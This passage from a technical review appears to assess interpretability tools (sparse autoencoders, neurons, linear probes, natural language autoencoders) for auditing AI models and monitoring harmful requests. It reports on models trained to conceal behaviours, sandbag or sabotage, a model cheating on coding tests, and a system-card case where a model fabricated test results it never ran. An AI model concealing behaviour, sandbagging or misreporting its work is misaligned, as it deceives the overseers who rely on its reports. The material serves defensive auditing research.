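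Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator agent that solved the same game in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. The agent tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning. This is the best evidence for using model internals in a search, but it comes from a single target model, and the researchers had also used this game to develop the agent.

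Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *AuditBench*. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each model learned its behaviour from either example conversations or documents describing it, and was then trained in one of two ways not to confess it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

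The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The most helpful added tool had a second language model write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the chat format. This raised the success rate to 58.0%. SAEs gave little benefit overall. The SAE tool ran 50 general questions through the model, listed the 50 most active features at each token, and used a language model to discard positions where the features had no common theme.

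In one case the SAE clearly helped. The target was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws, and the SAE showed features for AI governance and for criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. Other tools helped more:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| SAE | 8 |
| Activation oracle | 14 |
| Varied prompts, with the start of the reply supplied | 15 |
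| Varied prompts, continued as plain text | 15 |

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The SAE revealed something that chat alone had not, but an auditor with the better prompting tools would probably have found the behaviour without it. Also, Sheshadri and colleagues picked this case because the tool made a difference.

The agent sometimes failed to use a good clue from the SAE. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that contained the expected test answers. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never looked for the cheating. A more capable agent might have looked for it, so the results for SAEs could improve as agents do.

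The type of training mattered as much as the tool. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the five tools that use model internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. This is worrying for an audit because a model that really conceals something may be more like the models with the stronger training. However, researchers deliberately added a behaviour to all of these models by narrow fine-tuning, and nobody knows which group resembles a naturally misaligned model.

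Other games show how much an audit's success depends on whether models conceal their behavior. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors had to detect models that hide their abilities. They classified only one of five models correctly, and two of five once they could also train the models.

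For an audit, the evidence favours behavioural tests with varied prompts, along with a search of the training data if the developer allows it. A dictionary is worth adding as a source of ideas, but it is much less useful for ruling problems out. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, on artificial data with known features, three of four leading kinds of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. If real models are anything like this, the lack of a "deception" feature in the dictionary is very weak evidence that the model has none. Prototypes don't solve this problem, because a short list of them tends to miss rare behaviour.

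None of the 13 sets of tools let the agent inspect neurons. The neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B suggest that a neuron search could work, but someone should add neurons to the benchmark to test this inference. Until then, it makes sense to check any internal tool by giving a second auditor the same model and the same amount of time, but not the tool. If both auditors find the problem, the finding didn't depend on the tool, though the tool may have saved effort or added confidence.

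### What developers report in system cards

A system card is a developer's description of how it tested a new model. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on the model's internals that covers large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning and the role of "transgressive action" features. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of these methods, the features came from an SAE trained on activations about two thirds of the way through the model, and researchers used gradients to find which ones had causal effects. The feature labels included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion".

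By September the main tool had changed to a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes the activation at one token in ordinary words. In the audit reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, an investigator agent read transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning and looked for places where the NLA's descriptions differed from what the model had written. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed them. Anthropic concluded that none indicated significant misalignment.

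In one example, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that "in my runs" the second version won decisively. The NLA's descriptions indicated that the model had never run the game and was making up the result. A careful reader could have caught the false claim from the transcript, because the session had no tools for running code. Beyond what the transcript shows, the descriptions suggest that the model represented the claim as false, rather than being confused about what it had done.

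In the second example, the model spent many simulated months supporting a user who had become dependent on it, and behaved well. Nobody in the conversation mentioned a test, yet the NLA repeatedly described it as a graded exercise. The transcript contained much less evidence that the model suspected a test than the first example's did, although much later the model briefly considered in its visible reasoning whether the scenario was a roleplay. The NLA's description matters to an auditor because good behaviour during a suspected test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

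Like an SAE, an NLA can introduce its own errors, but it is harder to check. An outsider can test an SAE feature by ablating its fixed direction, but a sentence from an NLA doesn't identify any particular part of the network to change.

The most useful assessment of these tools is *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), written partly by Anthropic's own researchers. It describes a system that looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary transcripts and tries to explain it. For each behaviour, an agent ran 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt and sampling new responses to see how often the behaviour still occurred. This produced a large set of "would this edit change the behaviour?" questions with known answers.

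They gave the questions to another agent, usually based on Claude Opus 4.8. It could always read the transcript, and in some runs it could also consult an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle up to five times. None of the three improved its predictions. This result held for two target models and for agents from three model families. The tools sometimes helped. In one case, the NLA's description of what the model was doing pointed to the misleading parameter names that had caused a coding error. But misleading or irrelevant output cancelled out such gains. The tools' output usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which the transcript already showed, but almost never indicated that one caused the other.

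Karvonen and colleagues point out that these behaviours were mostly simple, and that the more sophisticated ones in system cards, such as fooling a grader, might have clearer internal representations. System cards also often contain claims about what a model believed rather than what caused its behaviour, but such claims tend to imply a cause. For example, the claim that a model saw a permissions bypass as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions otherwise. An auditor could test this by forbidding the bypass in the prompt and checking whether the model still does it. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims from these tools as only suggestive, and separating what the tool revealed from what the transcript already showed.

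### Confirming a suspected mechanism

An auditor who already suspects a mechanism can test particular units. Real neurons are often a good choice for these tests, as the studies of verb agreement and addition showed, but an auditor's suspicions will usually concern something less clearly defined than grammar.

Shabalin and Piotrowski give a small example using Gemma 3 27B, which can produce text expressing strong distress. Other researchers had elicited such text by giving models impossible arithmetic puzzles and rejecting their answers over three turns. Shabalin and Piotrowski condensed this into one short prompt and added a steering vector, a direction that pushes the model's activations towards distress. They then used RelP to trace the vector's effect through the MLP neurons, and used Claude Haiku to select the neurons whose descriptions fitted apology or distress. They got a readable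 graph of relevant neurons without having to train a transcoder.

An auditor can easily read too much into such a graph. The filter kept only neurons that looked relevant, so their apparent relevance isn't evidence that the graph is right. Neurons with less obvious descriptions may contribute much of the effect. The graph also traces the effect of an added vector on a shortened prompt, and distress that builds up over a real conversation might involve other neurons. To confirm the mechanism, an auditor would ablate the whole group of neurons in the original three-turn conversation, without the steering vector, and measure how often the distressed text still appears.

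Testing the whole group matters because the network may have back-ups, as it did with the "an" neurons. Goodfire noticed a similar problem with learned features. Its SAE often contained "echo" features, which respond to similar inputs. Strengthening one was usually enough to bring out a behaviour, but preventing the behaviour often required suppressing several. An auditor who suppresses a single feature and sees no change could therefore wrongly conclude that the mechanism isn't involved.

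Descriptions can also mislead when a feature fires on punctuation or on the special tokens that mark turns in a chat. The label describes the token, but the feature may be storing information about the whole conversation. Goodfire's automatic labels were poor for some of the most influential features because those often fire on such tokens. An auditor who selects units by label, as in the distress graph, could exclude these features first.

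Neurons seem the best starting point for this job, at least when the behaviour has a clear numerical measure, because an outsider can repeat the ablation from a list of indices. When several neurons jointly encode a quantity, as in the cycles used for addition, the auditor also needs learned directions to read their combined output. This recommendation is inferred from studies of known behaviours, since the auditing games above did not test neuron circuits. The result would be more convincing if the auditor also ran two controls, ablating random groups of neurons with similar activity and editing the prompt to remove the suspected cause. The prompt edit needs no access to the model's internals, and if the behaviour persists after the edit, the explanation is probably wrong or incomplete.

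### Monitoring a known concept

Monitoring is the job with the clearest comparison. The auditor knows what to look for, such as requests for harmful help, and wants an alarm that works on new prompts. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which computes

$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

from an activation vector $x$ and raises an alarm if $s$ exceeds a threshold. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ from labelled examples. A probe is therefore also a learned direction, but one that comes from labels for a single concept.

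In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared probes with SAE features on Gemma 2 9B. Their training set had 4,046 prompts, some asking for harmful help and some harmless. To make the task harder, they disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They also made some harmful-looking requests innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. A further 3,850 prompts came from other data sets and used jailbreaks and disguises that the training set lacked.

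The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and above 0.999 on new kinds. No single SAE feature could separate even the training examples well. Probes that used about 20 features did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new kinds. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

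Part of the problem was that the SAE lost information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the probe's score fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on new ones. An SAE can apparently do well in ordinary tests and still lose information that a monitor needs for unusual inputs. The DeepMind team reduced its work on SAEs after this and several other negative results.

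The SAE also helped by exposing a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was detecting question marks, which worked because only the harmless data contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison, which presumably improved the linear probe too. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods, such as reading the texts on which a linear probe scores highest, could also reveal such flaws, so an auditor can get much of this benefit without an SAE.

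Results on other concepts mostly agree. Smith and colleagues report that Apollo Research also found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. But an Anthropic team found that SAEs were slightly better at detecting biological misuse when the team used each feature's highest activity anywhere in the prompt. The DeepMind study didn't test neurons. In sparse probing, single neurons did at least as well as single transcoder features, so a few neurons might do as well as a few SAE features here. There is no reason yet to expect them to beat a full linear probe.

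A probe is also fairly easy to audit. Its archive consists of $w$, $b$, the layer, the token position, the threshold and the labelled examples. Logistic regression with a penalty on the squared size of the weights has a single best solution, so an outsider who repeats the training on the same data should get the same direction from any starting point. That is a large advantage over a dictionary, although different labelled examples could still give a different probe.

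However, a probe that scores well in one study may not make a useful alarm. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests in four model families. On prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, the probes did clearly better than methods that used only the words. On an independent set, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. At that rate, in a log of 100 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones of this kind, a probe that caught every harmful request would also raise 290 to 420 false alarms.

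The evidence therefore favours a linear probe for monitoring, with two checks. One is to train a classifier on the words of the prompts alone and compare it with the probe, to see how much the activations add. The other is to choose the threshold on labelled examples from the log the auditor will monitor, because a threshold set on one data set did not carry over to another. A low alarm rate on ordinary traffic is weak evidence that the probe will rarely flag harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, so these need a separate test.

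### Comparing checkpoints

Developers keep training their models, so an auditor may need to know what changed between two versions. In Anthropic's review of Mythos 5.1, for example, all the activations in the analysis came from an early snapshot, so the findings apply to the released model only if later training did not change the relevant parts.

If the auditor wants to follow a known concept, a linear probe is again the best-supported choice. The 2026 study of probe transfer tested probes from a base model on two successors, one trained to reason and one trained to chat. Training had rotated the direction for harmful requests by up to 35°, but the old probes separated the prompts about as well as before. This is less surprising given that two directions 35° apart still have a cosine similarity of 0.82. The old probes could perform worse after a larger rotation, or on a concept that the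 new training specifically targeted. The auditor can check by training a new probe on the new checkpoint and comparing it with the old one on the same prompts.

When auditors don't know how training changed a model, comparing its activations from before and after can help them find out. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Julian Minder and colleagues gave an agent the activations from before and after fine-tuning, and it identified the subject of the fine-tuning data significantly better than agents that could only prompt the models. Those fine-tunes were narrow, and narrow fine-tunes tend to leave clear traces. A general training run changes many things at once, so it could be much harder to tell which changes matter.

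Neurons keep the same index from one checkpoint to the next, but their function can change, as Wilam found in a code model. It makes sense to select neurons separately in each checkpoint, then ablate both lists in both models. If ablating the old list no longer has an effect in the new model but ablating the new list has a strong one, the function has moved to other neurons. If neither list has much effect in the new model, the function may have weakened or spread out, and a behavioural test can help tell which.

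If an auditor trains a new dictionary for each checkpoint, many features will fail to match simply because the random seeds differ, so an unmatched feature does not by itself show that the model changed. Applying one fixed dictionary to both checkpoints avoids this problem but can make a small change look large. For example, if a feature has a threshold of 0.5 and further training raises its typical input from 0.45 to 0.55, the feature goes from inactive to active. An auditor could compare the inputs before the threshold is applied, and check whether the dictionary reconstructs both checkpoints' activations equally well. None of the studies above tested these procedures in an audit, so a reported change should also come with prompts on which the two versions behave differently.
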